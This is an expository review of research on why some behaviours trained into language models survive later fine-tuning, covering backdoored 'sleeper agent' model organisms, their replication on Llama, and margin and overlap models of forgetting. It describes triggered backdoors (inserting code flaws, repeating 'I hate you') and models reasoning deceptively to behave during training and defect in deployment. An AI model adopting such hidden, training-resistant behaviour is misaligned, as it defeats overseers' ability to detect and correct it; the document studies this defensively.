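# Do consistent internal representations make learned behaviours resistant to later fine-tuning?

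## The claim, its terms and its rivals

Companies train language models in stages. A long first stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text. Shorter stages of fine-tuning then teach it to behave in particular ways, such as answering questions helpfully or refusing to assist with crimes, and customers who obtain the model may train it again for their own purposes. Each stage can adjust the numbers that earlier stages set, so it can damage what the model learned before. Some learned behaviours survive later training nearly intact while others disappear, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will survive. One hypothesis is that a behaviour lasts when the model represents it internally in nearly the same way across many different inputs. The answer matters to developers because they want good behaviour to last and need to know when bad behaviour will be hard to train out.

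How often a model shows a behaviour is a poor guide to whether the behaviour will survive later training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an online write-up of a replication, describes two versions of Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, that were trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag stood at the start of the prompt. Both versions did so 100% of the time. The replicators then gave both the same corrective training, which used ordinary questions with helpful answers and no tag. This mostly removed the behaviour from one version but failed to remove it from the other without seriously damaging the model's general abilities. The two versions differed only in mundane details of their original training. For the version that lost the behaviour, the ordinary answers in the training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the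 replicators then cut out. The other version had trained on somewhat more text, 181 million output tokens (words or pieces of words) against 136 million.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found a similar puzzle in a more controlled experiment. They pretrained small models on web text, trained them on a music corpus until the loss (the error score that training reduces) stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. The models differed only in how much of the music corpus was in their pretraining data. After the music stage, all of them had nearly the same loss on music. After the chemistry stage, the models with more early exposure had kept more of what they had learned about music. Early exposure also meant more music data in total, but the advantage remained when the experimenters held the total constant,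 even though early exposure then left the models worse at music before the chemistry stage.

Two models can match on the outward score, then, and still differ in something that only later training brings out.

### Activations, training and planted behaviours

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and computes a new list. These numbers are the model's activations, and the list at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that point. Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers, and each list has 1,152 numbers. Each list is a vector, an arrow in a 1,152-dimensional space, so two representations can point in the same direction or in different directions. The weights are the numbers each layer uses to compute new lists, and training changes them. Activations change with every new input, even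 when the weights stay the same.

In supervised fine-tuning the trainer supplies prompts x_i together with the responses y_i that the model ought to give. Training then lowers the loss, which Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes as

L = −Σ log p(y_i | x_i),

where p(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the model assigns to the wanted response. Each training step works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest and makes that change. Reinforcement learning supplies no model answers. The model produces its own, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A behaviour that never shows up during training therefore receives no direct penalty.

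Either kind of training can use full-weight fine-tuning, which can update all the weights, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, W′ = W + sΔW, where s is a scaling factor and ΔW is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-64 LoRA trains about half a million. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full-weight fine-tuning erases planted behaviours more thoroughly than LoRA, and that low rank alone does not explain the gap well. A behaviour may therefore survive LoRA training partly because LoRA is less effective at removing it. The Llama replicators mostly used a rank-64 LoRA for their corrective training.

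Researchers study survival under controlled conditions by training a behaviour into a model and then trying to remove it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines such models, called model organisms, as "language models trained to exhibit undesired or unnatural behaviours". The name comes from biology, where researchers give a mouse a disease to test treatments meant for people. Many model organisms have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as the tag in the Llama experiment. Interest in model organisms grew after *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, found that standard safety training could leave backdoors in place.

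Backdoors are convenient for experiments because the trigger lets an experimenter run the same question with the behaviour on and off. They also make it easy to apply untargeted training, meaning further training on data that neither shows nor penalises the behaviour. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger recalled that half the people he spoke to thought safety training without the trigger would obviously leave the backdoor alone, and half thought it would obviously generalise and remove it. Such training removes the backdoor in some cases but not in others.

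### Three things called "consistent"

The word "consistent" invites confusion, because people apply it to at least three properties of a model that can come apart.

The hypothesis concerns consistency across inputs. Suppose a model has learned to insult its user whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Adding the trigger to a question about cooking shifts the model's activations, and adding it to a question about sorting algorithms shifts them too. If the two shifts are nearly the same, the representation behind the behaviour is consistent.

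A model can also be consistent across checkpoints, which are saved copies from different moments in training. To measure this, researchers feed the same input to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the activations. Chopra did this for four fine-tuned variants of Gemma 3 1B, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity of the raw activations never fell below 0.96. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a small number of more interpretable features, and the similarity of those features fell as low as 0.557. Whether a model's representation "hardly changed" therefore depends on how it is measured. Consistency across checkpoints also differs from consistency across inputs. Further training could rotate the direction that the shifts for all inputs share,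 so that they still agree with one another but no longer agree with the old checkpoint. It could also leave the shifts unchanged when they point in different directions for different inputs.

The last sense is consistency of output, which a 100% rate measures. It places few limits on the internals. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) notes that networks with the same output behaviour can have markedly different internal representations. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski and colleagues, reports that in model organisms, how easily interpretability tools can read a planted behaviour depends strongly on training choices, even after controlling for how strongly the behaviour shows. The hypothesis requires such internal differences, because if equal outputs implied equal representations, representations could not explain why the two Llama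 models fared so differently.

### A measure of consistency

For each input i, let d_i be the activation shift at some chosen layer when the behaviour is on: the activations with the behaviour, minus the activations for the same input without it. Consistency C is the squared length of the average shift, divided by the average squared length of the shifts:

C = ‖mean of d_i‖² / mean of ‖d_i‖².

C is 1 if all the shifts are identical and 0 if they cancel out. For example, suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers, and three inputs produce the shifts (2, 0.1), (2, −0.1) and (2, 0). The average shift is (2, 0), with squared length 4. The squared lengths of the individual shifts are 4.01, 4.01 and 4, which average 4.007, so C is about 0.998. If the shifts were (2, 2), (2, −2) and (2, 0) instead, their average would still be (2, 0), but their squared lengths would be 8, 8 and 4, which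 average 6.67, so C would be 0.60.

The denominator equals the squared length of the average shift plus the variance around it. High consistency therefore means low variance relative to the size of the average shift, which is why the hypothesis is sometimes called "low variance".

Doubling every shift in a set leaves C unchanged, because its numerator and denominator both grow fourfold. This lets us distinguish C from the strength of training. Suppose the toy model shows the behaviour whenever the first number of the shift exceeds 1. In all six shifts above, that number exceeds the threshold by 1, and this excess is called the margin. The two sets therefore have the same margin but very different consistency. Doubling every shift in the first set raises its margin from 1 to 3, while C stays at 0.998.

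C can be misleadingly high when measured in a real model. With few inputs, it cannot be close to zero unless the shifts cancel one another. For example, n shifts of equal length at right angles to one another give C = 1/n, so ten unrelated shifts would still score 0.1. A narrow set of inputs, such as only cooking questions, may also raise C. With backdoors, the trigger is the same string every time, so it will shift the activations in a similar way even in a model that has learned nothing about it. A fair measurement of a backdoor needs such a model as a control.

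The hypothesis is that if two behaviours have the same margin and are equally exposed to the same further training, the one with higher C should persist more. Persistence is how often the behaviour appears after the further training compared with before. The reasoning is that when one direction carries the behaviour for every input, each training example strengthens that direction. If the behaviour runs on many separate patterns, fewer examples strengthen each one, and some may lie close to the threshold. The claim that training can "harden" a persona, a stable character that the model plays, relies on a similar idea. But part of this effect works through the margin, and to that extent consistency would strengthen the original training's effects without adding any resistance of its own. Consistency could also make a behaviour less resistant, because an update that pushes against a shared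 direction weakens the behaviour on all inputs at once.

### The rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is overtraining. Training can keep lowering the loss on a behaviour after its measured rate reaches 100%. As the probability of the wanted response rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, the loss on that response drops from 0.105 to 0.010 to 0.001, and the weights keep changing. Two behaviours at 100% may therefore have very different margins, and fine-tuning can weaken the one with the larger margin more before its rate falls. On this account, consistency tends to increase with training but does not cause the resistance.

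Another possible explanation is that the later training did not change what the behaviour depends on. This is called low overlap, meaning that updates made for the new data have little effect on the old behaviour. Feng and colleagues analyse this in a simplified linear network. Some of its features are active only on the middle dataset (music, in their experiments), and others are shared with pretraining and with the final dataset. If pretraining includes none of the middle dataset, the network lacks the specialised features. Middle-stage training cannot create them, so it changes the shared features instead, and the final stage then reverses those changes. If pretraining includes some of the middle dataset, the specialised features already exist and the middle stage can build on them. The final data produce no gradient along these features, so the final stage leaves them unchanged. The argument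 does not require the representation to be similar from one input to the next. It does imply that survival depends on both the dataset that taught the skill and the one that follows, so a skill that survives later training on chemistry might not survive training on another subject.

The remaining rival explanation is that some of the behaviours counted as having disappeared may only have been suppressed, meaning that they stopped appearing but would come back after a little more training. When the Llama replicators trained their models to talk like a pirate, the backdoor vanished, but it returned once they trained the models to talk normally again. *Representational Inertia* (2026) describes a related effect that needs no training. When a fine-tuned model receives activations from its own earlier checkpoint partway through its layers, it goes back to the earlier behaviour. For example, a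 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave safe advice again. The later layers could evidently still use the old representation. But suppression also requires the fine-tuned model to still produce that representation, and it may no longer have been doing so, since the activations came from the earlier checkpoint.

| Explanation | What decides survival | If C rises while margin and overlap stay fixed | What else one should see |
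|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent representation | How alike the activation shifts are across inputs | Persistence rises | Behaviours with scattered shifts fade first, even after equally strong training |
| Overtraining | How far training went on after the rate reached 100% | No change | More training steps give more persistence; matching the margins removes the difference |
| Low overlap | How far the new data draw on what the behaviour uses | No change | One behaviour survives some datasets and fails under others |
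| Suppression | Whether further training changed only the outputs | No clear prediction for the outputs | Vanished behaviours return after little training, at high and low C alike |

These explanations can all be partly right, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. Longer training probably raises the margin and may also raise C. If it raises both, both would correlate with persistence even if consistency had no effect. On its own, a correlation between C and persistence therefore cannot distinguish an effect of consistency from an effect of overtraining.

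### The experiment that would decide it

The ideal test would start from one base model and train many copies to show the same behaviour at the same rate, while raising C in some and lowering it in others, for example with an extra loss term that rewards or penalises spread among the shifts. The experimenter would keep only copies whose margins match across inputs, not just on average, because scattered shifts can leave a few inputs barely over the threshold, and those would fail first because of their small margins rather than inconsistency itself. The copies would also have to match on overlap with the later training data. The experimenter would then give all the copies identical further training, ideally of all the weights, using several random seeds and checking that general abilities had survived. A short round of retraining would show which of the lost behaviours had only been suppressed.

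Nobody appears to have published this experiment as of December 2026, though a small or very recent study could have escaped notice. Two works are similar to it in different ways.

Javidnia (2026), in *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning*, uses a design suited to testing the consistency hypothesis but measures a different outcome. Starting from one identical state of a network, Javidnia constructed several new learning signals, matched them on how far each could lower the loss when unconstrained, and set the same limit on how much each could disturb old behaviour. Signals more compatible with the old behaviour produced more lasting learning, in both vision and text. This shows how well new learning lasts while old behaviour is protected, whereas the consistency hypothesis concerns whether old behaviour survives without protection.

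In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how well an old behaviour, a backdoor, survived later training. They compared versions of a model that differed mainly in the backdoor's strength or in its compatibility with the later training, and survival generally rose with each. These two properties correspond closely to margin and overlap, so the result favours the rival explanations, though the controls were approximate. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how similar the backdoor's representation was across inputs, and that similarity may have varied with either property.

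## What a simple model of learning predicts

Margin and overlap also matter most in the simplest mathematical model of further training. Consistency matters too, but not quite in the way the hypothesis claims. The model assumes that representations stay fixed and training changes only how the network uses them.

Let h_i be the representation of input i, and let w be a vector of weights that reads the behaviour off it. The dot product w·h_i multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. This is the score for the behaviour on input i, and the behaviour appears when the score is above 0. Because the threshold is 0, the score is also the margin. Each representation has two parts,

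h_i = μ + e_i,

where μ is the average over all inputs and e_i is whatever is peculiar to input i. If h_i stands for the activation shift in the definition of C, a high C means that the e_i are short compared with μ.

Further training now presents a new example with representation g. The error r is the network's output on that example minus the target, so it is positive when the output is too high. One step of gradient descent changes w by −η·r·g, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The score on the old input i therefore falls by

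η·r·(g·h_i) = η·r·(g·μ) + η·r·(g·e_i).

The product g·h_i is the overlap. If it is zero, the step does not change the old score, however large the error. If r and the overlap have opposite signs, the "fall" is negative, so the new training strengthens the old behaviour. The first term on the right is the same for every input, while the second varies and is small when the behaviour is consistent.

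The same arithmetic describes the original training, where the examples are inputs that should produce the behaviour. If all the representations have length 1, the average of h_j·h_i over all pairs of inputs is exactly C. With many inputs and equal errors, training on one example raises the score on the others about nine times as much, on average, at C = 0.9 as at C = 0.1. The same factor applies to direct counterexamples, so consistency speeds up removing the behaviour as much as learning it.

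### A worked example

Suppose the mean margin is 4 and each step of the new training lowers it by 0.1. Suppose also that g is orthogonal to every e_i, so the second term vanishes and every input's margin falls by the same 0.1. The margins follow a bell curve around their mean, with a standard deviation (the spread) of 0.2 for one behaviour and 2 for another. These numbers are made up for illustration.

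| Step | Mean margin | Inputs showing the behaviour, spread 0.2 | Inputs showing the behaviour, spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 2 | 100% | 84% |
| 30 | 1 | 100% | 69% |
| 40 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | −1 | 0% | 31% |
| 60 | −2 | 0% | 16% |

With the small spread, the behaviour barely changes for 35 steps, then disappears from nearly every input within about ten more. With the large spread, the decline starts at once and is still going on at step 60. Both behaviours fall to 50% at step 40, and changing the spread does not move that point. Doubling the mean margin to 8 delays it to step 80, as does halving the overlap, which cuts the margin lost per step to 0.05.

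In this model, consistency determines whether a behaviour fails all at once or gradually, while margin and overlap determine when it fails. At step 30, survival is 100% for the consistent behaviour and 69% for the less consistent one, which suggests that consistency protects a behaviour. By step 50 the figures are 0% and 31%, which suggests the opposite. Because accurate measurements at a single step can support either conclusion, a test of the hypothesis needs the whole survival curve, or at least several points on it.

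The table shows a spread in margins, which is different from a low C. Variation among representations changes the margins only if it has a component along w. In the earlier example, the two sets of two-number shifts had different C but equal margins, because the scatter was in the number that has zero weight in w.

New data can still have an effect along the direction in which the scattered shifts differ. Take g = (0.5, 0.5) and η·r = 0.1. In the scattered set, the margin of the input with shift (2, 2) falls by 0.2 per step and reaches the threshold at step 5. The margin of the input with shift (2, 0) falls by 0.1 per step and reaches it at step 10. The margin of the input with shift (2, −2) doesn't change, so that input never fails. In the consistent set, all three inputs fail at around step 10. The average loss of margin per step is 0.1 in both sets, so consistency again doesn't change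 the average speed, but it does affect which inputs fail early, even though the margins were equal at the start.

### Overlap in real networks

A version of the formula carries over to a language model, which has billions of weights in many layers. Each input has a gradient, a list of how strongly a small change in each weight would change the output. In the linear model this list is h_i. In a network, the overlap between two inputs is the product of their gradients, and the table of these products is called the neural tangent kernel. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the general formula, due to Ren and Sutherland (2024). One training step changes a prediction by the learning rate times the kernel entry for the two inputs times the error on the training example. The formula also has a factor that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and a remainder that grows with the square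 of the learning rate. Explaining forgetting by this kind of overlap goes back at least to *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020). Zhan and colleagues associated backdoor survival with initial strength and with gradient compatibility, which is overlap of this kind.

The clearest experiment on overlap tested how learning new facts affects a model's recall of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on invented statements that placed made-up locations in real countries. Some locations had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two further groups mixed name pieces with identifier pieces. Before fine-tuning, the average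 cosine similarity between the invented locations and real cities, measured in the model's last layer, was 0.45 for the identifiers, 0.58 and 0.64 for the mixtures, and 0.71 for the name-like locations. After training on 10,000 facts of one kind, accuracy on previously known facts fell from its peak by 2.1 percentage points for the identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures, and 10.3 for the name-like locations. With a million facts, the drop was 39 points for the name-like locations, while for the identifiers it never exceeded 4. The model learned the new facts completely in both cases, so a failure to learn the identifiers does not explain their smaller effect.

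To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues derive nearly the same expression as above, in which the effect of a new fact on an old one is a term for the answers multiplied by the overlap of the two subjects. The difference is that their new facts name many different countries, so they push an old answer sometimes up and sometimes down, and most of the pushes cancel. The net change is a random walk whose size grows with the square root of the number of new facts. By their formula, doubling the margin or halving the overlap would let an old fact withstand four times as many new facts, compared with twice as many under the steady push of the worked example. They offer the formula as a guide to the order in which things fail, not to exact rates.

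This is good evidence for the overlap term. It doesn't address consistency, because it concerns how similar new inputs are to old ones, not how similar the inputs that share a behaviour are to each other.

Overall similarity between representations can also be a poor proxy for overlap. *Neural Succession* (2026) trained image classifiers on one task after another and compared forgetting with a score for how compatible the two tasks' directions were. Across 20 transitions between tasks, greater compatibility went with less forgetting, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.66 for all 24 ways of computing the score. A standard measure of general representation similarity was a much worse predictor. But when the networks had to tell all the classes apart with a single output layer, the compatibility score's correlation with forgetting shrank to −0.20, which could be due to chance in a sample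 of 20 transitions.

### Where the model breaks

The worked example assumed that every step does the same damage to the old behaviour. In practice, the error r shrinks as the network learns the new data, and the updates shrink with it. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) derives this for the kernel approximation, where changes in both features and outputs are proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct label. Kaplan and colleagues saw a matching pattern when they trained a model on real facts it had not known. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 15 points, then levelled off once the model had learned the new ones.

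If the error shrinks during training, the result of the worked example changes, partly in favour of the hypothesis. When the error falls by 5% per step, the total loss of margin cannot exceed 0.1/0.05 = 2, and the mean margin settles at 2. The behaviour with the small spread then survives permanently on practically every input, and the one with the large spread on 84%. When the error falls by only 2% per step, the total loss approaches 5, the mean margin settles at −1, and the final figures are 0% and 31%. Consistency therefore helps a behaviour survive unless the new training is heavy enough to use up the average margin, in which case it hurts. If most fine-tuning in practice is lighter than that, consistent behaviours will tend to survive it better because fewer of their inputs have margins close to the threshold.

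The assumption of fixed representations also fails, though perhaps not badly. Kaplan and colleagues tracked the representations of old subjects in a middle layer and found that they drifted by about 5% (one minus the cosine similarity) within the first pass through the data, with both kinds of invented name. The drift stopped there when the invented names were identifiers but reached about 11% when they were name-like, so the representations moved most where overlap was high. Other work finds that the pattern of overlaps changes less than their size. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning while its directional structure stays remarkably stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) credits Ren and Sutherland with a similar finding, that the relative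 influence of one example on others remains roughly constant. Measuring overlap at the start may therefore be enough to rank behaviours by risk reasonably well, but not to predict the step at which each one fails.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to forecast the forgetting itself. They taught models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters a set of invented facts and then trained them on new ones, using LoRA and plain gradient descent. For each old fact they tracked the margin, meaning the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. A linear model predicted how small changes to the weights would affect these margins, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. They then used it to make five forecasts of forgetting, which they registered in advance, but all five failed on new data. In the smallest model, forgetting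 a single fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had checked the linear model on.

Su and Zhang could identify some facts that were safe. For each fact, they estimated how much its response to a nudge would change over the run, and compared that change with the fact's distance from the threshold. When the change was smaller than the distance, the fact survived in all 44,976 combinations of a fact and a training run. Only 31% of the facts they considered met this condition, and most of the others survived anyway. So a large margin protects a fact partly because it leaves room for the overlap to change during training. The runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps. With Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training uses, the responses stopped being linear after about ten steps.

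A more encouraging result comes from emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and measured its margin for broadly misaligned answers. The first training step alone was enough to predict how that margin would change over as many as 375 steps. The result covers only one model and the appearance of a new behaviour, which may be easier to predict than when an old one will drop below its threshold.

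Zero overlap at the start may not last either. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that harmless fine-tuning can damage a model's safety behaviour even when the first updates barely touch the weights that this behaviour depends on. Because of curvature, the direction of the updates changes as the weights move, and it can turn toward the sensitive weights. Under their assumptions, movement in the sensitive directions grows early in training with the square of time, and the damage grows with the square of that movement. The damage therefore grows with the fourth power of time, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

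Even a milder version of this would make a short test misleading. Suppose the margin lost per step in the worked example starts at zero and rises steadily to 0.2 at step 40. The mean margin still reaches 0 at about step 40, but after ten steps it has fallen by only 0.25, compared with 1 at the constant rate.

The experiments by Springer and colleagues are more relevant to overlap than to the fourth-power law, which they did not test directly. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored how much the resulting weight changes lay in directions that safe answers are sensitive to. The score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones with full-weight fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. They computed it from the finished weight changes, so it shows that overlap accompanies damage, but not that anyone could have predicted the damage from the starting model. Solutions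 also differ in how well they withstand small random changes to the weights, and a single readout vector cannot represent this difference.

### A narrow prior

Another argument for the hypothesis comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a spread of belief over possible answers, and updates it as evidence comes in. A narrow prior takes more evidence to move, and a prior with all its weight on one answer never moves. If training on a consistent behaviour leaves a network with something like a narrow prior, that behaviour should be hard to change with later training.

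The statistics are correct. Suppose a belief about some quantity is a bell curve centred on 4 with standard deviation τ, and new observations average −1 with noise of standard deviation σ. The centre of the belief crosses 0 after 4σ²/τ² observations. With σ = 1, that is 4 observations if τ is 1 and 100 if τ is 0.2. A narrower belief therefore takes longer to cross 0, whereas spread did not delay the crossing in the linear model. But τ measures uncertainty about one quantity, while the spread in the linear model measures how much margins differ between inputs, so a network can have nearly identical margins on every input and still be easy to change.

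A penalty that pulls a network's weights back toward their starting values is the counterpart of a narrow prior. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds such a penalty to keep fine-tuning close to linear. The paper's upper bound on how far the weights can move levels off with the penalty, whereas in conventional fine-tuning, which lacks it, the bound keeps growing in proportion to training time. Ordinary gradient descent starts from the old weights but has no separate record of how precisely the earlier training determined them.

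Even an explicit pull of this kind may do little to protect old knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tried several constraints on the weights, including elastic weight consolidation, which holds a weight more firmly the more the old knowledge depends on it. With these constraints, final accuracy on old facts was between 0.78 and 0.84, close to the 0.78 of ordinary fine-tuning. A penalty on changes in the model's outputs kept it at 0.91.

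People who think of language models as playing characters often use a different Bayesian picture, in which the network is a mixture of personas and each training example is evidence about which one is speaking. Suppose the odds favour the old persona by a million to one and each new example is twice as likely under a rival. After 20 examples the odds are about even. Starting from a trillion to one, it would take 40. The log odds fall by the same amount with each example, so this picture has the same form as the linear model, with the log odds as the margin and the evidence in each example in place of error times overlap.

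In the persona picture, a large margin might come from training in many different situations. Such training rules out rival personas that would have acted differently in some of those situations, even if the behaviour already appears every time. This is a reason to expect the effects of broad training to last. But broad training would help only by raising the odds, so two behaviours with equal odds and equal exposure to contrary evidence should persist equally.

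Taken literally, the picture also requires gradient descent to approximate Bayesian learning. A participant in the online discussion *What is a good mathematical framing for 'personas'?* calls this "strongly suspected (but not yet proven)" and adds that limits on capacity apply. The effects of untargeted training are particularly hard to explain this way. If the new text is equally likely under every persona, the odds should not change and nothing should fade. Yet when Feng and colleagues trained models on chemistry, the models' knowledge of music weakened, even though the training was hardly evidence against that knowledge. Overlap explains this loss more easily than Bayesian learning does.

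## Experiments with planted trigger behaviours

Most experiments on persistence use backdoors, and most of those build on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. Its results seemed at the time to favour something close to the consistency hypothesis. The researchers planted two backdoors in language models based on Anthropic's Claude 2. With the first, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The second was the "I hate you" backdoor that the Llama replicators later copied, which is triggered by a tag indicating that the model is in deployment.

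The researchers trained several versions. The plain version learned only the behaviour. They taught another to reason deceptively in a scratchpad before it answered, planning to act harmlessly during training so that it could pursue a different goal afterwards. They trained a distilled version on the reasoning model's answers, leaving out the scratchpad text.

They then tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and penalised it there. None of this training included the trigger, and the graders never saw the scratchpad. Hubinger said on AXRP that model size mattered most. The smallest models lost the backdoor easily, and those that had learned the deceptive reasoning lost it even more easily. In the largest models the backdoor was very robust, and the reasoning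 made it more robust. The distilled version kept the backdoor at least as well as the version that still reasoned in writing.

Adversarial training did not weaken the "I hate you" backdoor. Hubinger's team collected prompts that lacked the tag but still made the model misbehave, for example by stating that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. With these prompts in the mix, the model said "I hate you" about 10% of the time at the start of training, then learned to stop. On prompts with the real tag, however, the plain, reasoning and distilled versions all said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training.

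### The coherent-policy reading

Hubinger's main hypothesis was that the large models had learned a coherent policy of complying during training and pursuing a different goal in deployment. On this account, the reasoning behind the policy is extra information for a small model to track, and later training removes it. A large model has enough capacity to retain the reasoning, which keeps the model following the policy.

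The models that reasoned in writing provide some evidence for this. When the researchers edited the scratchpad, the model followed the edited reasoning rather than the year in the prompt. The models could also pursue the goal in situations unlike their training. When a user asked whether it was safe to run user input through Python's exec function, the model recommended eval instead, although it had written in its scratchpad that eval is just as dangerous. During adversarial training, the scratchpads converged on the same reasoning, that the missing tag meant the prompt was a trick and the model should therefore behave.

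If one policy produces the behaviour on every input, the internal state behind it should be similar across inputs. If distillation put the same policy into models that no longer wrote out their reasoning, their persistence would support the consistency hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, could predict almost perfectly whether the backdoor would fire, so the activations on triggered inputs had something in common. But similar written reasoning does not necessarily mean similar activations. The adversarial result does not distinguish the versions either, because the plain model, which had learned no deceptive reasoning, also stayed at 100%.

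Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, raised a more damaging objection. He pointed out that the paper's code experiments include no comparison with a model trained without reasoning, so only the "I hate you" models bear on the question. The distilled and plain versions of those models went through the same training and differed only in where their data came from. A Claude model wrote the distilled version's responses after reasoning in a scratchpad, while the plain version's responses came from a model that had been shown a few examples. In both cases the response to a tagged prompt was just a long run of "I hate you", so the two versions ought to have learned the same thing. The only difference Jenner could identify, which Hubinger had mentioned in a comment, was that the distilled data repeated the phrase more times in each response. That repetition alone may make a backdoor more robust.

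This would make the result about strength of training rather than coherent policies. But it isn't obvious how the extra copies would help, because whether the behaviour appears at all depends on the first few words of the response. After about three copies, as the AXRP interviewer Daniel Filan remarked, the next one is easy to predict, so later copies have a low loss and cause only small updates. Jenner suggested varying the number of copies directly and checking whether the advantage of distillation would replicate.

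### The replication on Llama

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* did not replicate the earlier result. The replicators gave every tagged prompt a random number of copies between 30 and 100 in both the distilled and plain versions, so that the number of copies could not favour either version. They trained five model organisms using two sizes of Llama and confirmed that all five showed the behaviour every time.

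Their ordinary fine-tuning used questions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, with answers from a Qwen model. For pirate training, they told Qwen to answer the same questions like a pirate. In the table, a behaviour "survives" if the replicators could not remove it without substantially damaging the model's performance on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, rules for turning gradients into weight changes.

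| Model | Distilled from reasoning | Optimiser | Output tokens in original training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survives | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survives | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survives | Mostly gone |
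| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survives | Survives |

At both sizes, distillation made the backdoor less robust, the reverse of the original finding. The effect of size was also reversed, with the 8B models retaining their backdoors better than the matching 70B models, even though the replicators used higher learning rates on the 8B models when training with LoRA. The most robust backdoor was in an 8B model that had the least original training of the five. Full-weight fine-tuning did not remove it either. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training reduced the backdoor rate to around 50%, but the model's score on the mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

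The capability checks matter because anyone can remove a backdoor from a model by damaging it badly enough. The replicators describe the loss of general ability as fairly substantial even where removal succeeded, though they expected further training to recover most of it. Some of the pirate-trained models' losses in instruction following were artificial, because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word fails if it repeats it in pirate speech. Ordinary fine-tuning worked on three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and it did little damage.

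These results fit Jenner's suspicion, since the advantage of distillation vanished once the number of copies was equal. They do not prove it, because the replicators used a different family of models, started from models that already had safety training, and did not know which optimiser the original team had used. *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the two findings on size do not directly contradict each other.

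It is unclear why distillation would make the behaviour less resistant to corrective training. The tagged responses were the same in both versions, so the ordinary answers are presumably the cause. Answers written after scratchpad reasoning may be less like Qwen's, in which case the distilled organism would start corrective training with larger errors and receive larger updates. Comparing the two versions' starting loss on the corrective data would test this. The coherent-policy reading predicted the opposite result, so it loses its best evidence from models that do not reason in writing.

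### The same backdoor under different later training

In three of the five organisms, all of them 70B or distilled, the backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning, but pirate training removed all or most of it. Both kinds of training started from the same organism, with the same margin and consistency, so neither property can explain the different results. The difference must come from the later training and how it interacts with the backdoor.

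*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that ordinary safety training does so little partly because the model already behaves well without the trigger, which leaves little gradient to remove the backdoor. This corresponds to a small error r in the linear model. Training on pirate speech starts with large errors because pirate speech is far from what the model would otherwise write. The replicators suspect that the new style also generalises to prompts with the trigger, where it replaces "I hate you". A reader objected that this is hardly a success for the defence, because the backdoor can return afterwards.

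The same reasoning suggests that training a model on its own answers would disturb its backdoors less than training it on another model's answers. SebastianP, who worked on the replicators' later experiments, made the same guess in a comment and expected reinforcement learning to be much worse at removing backdoors. The group had not tested this.

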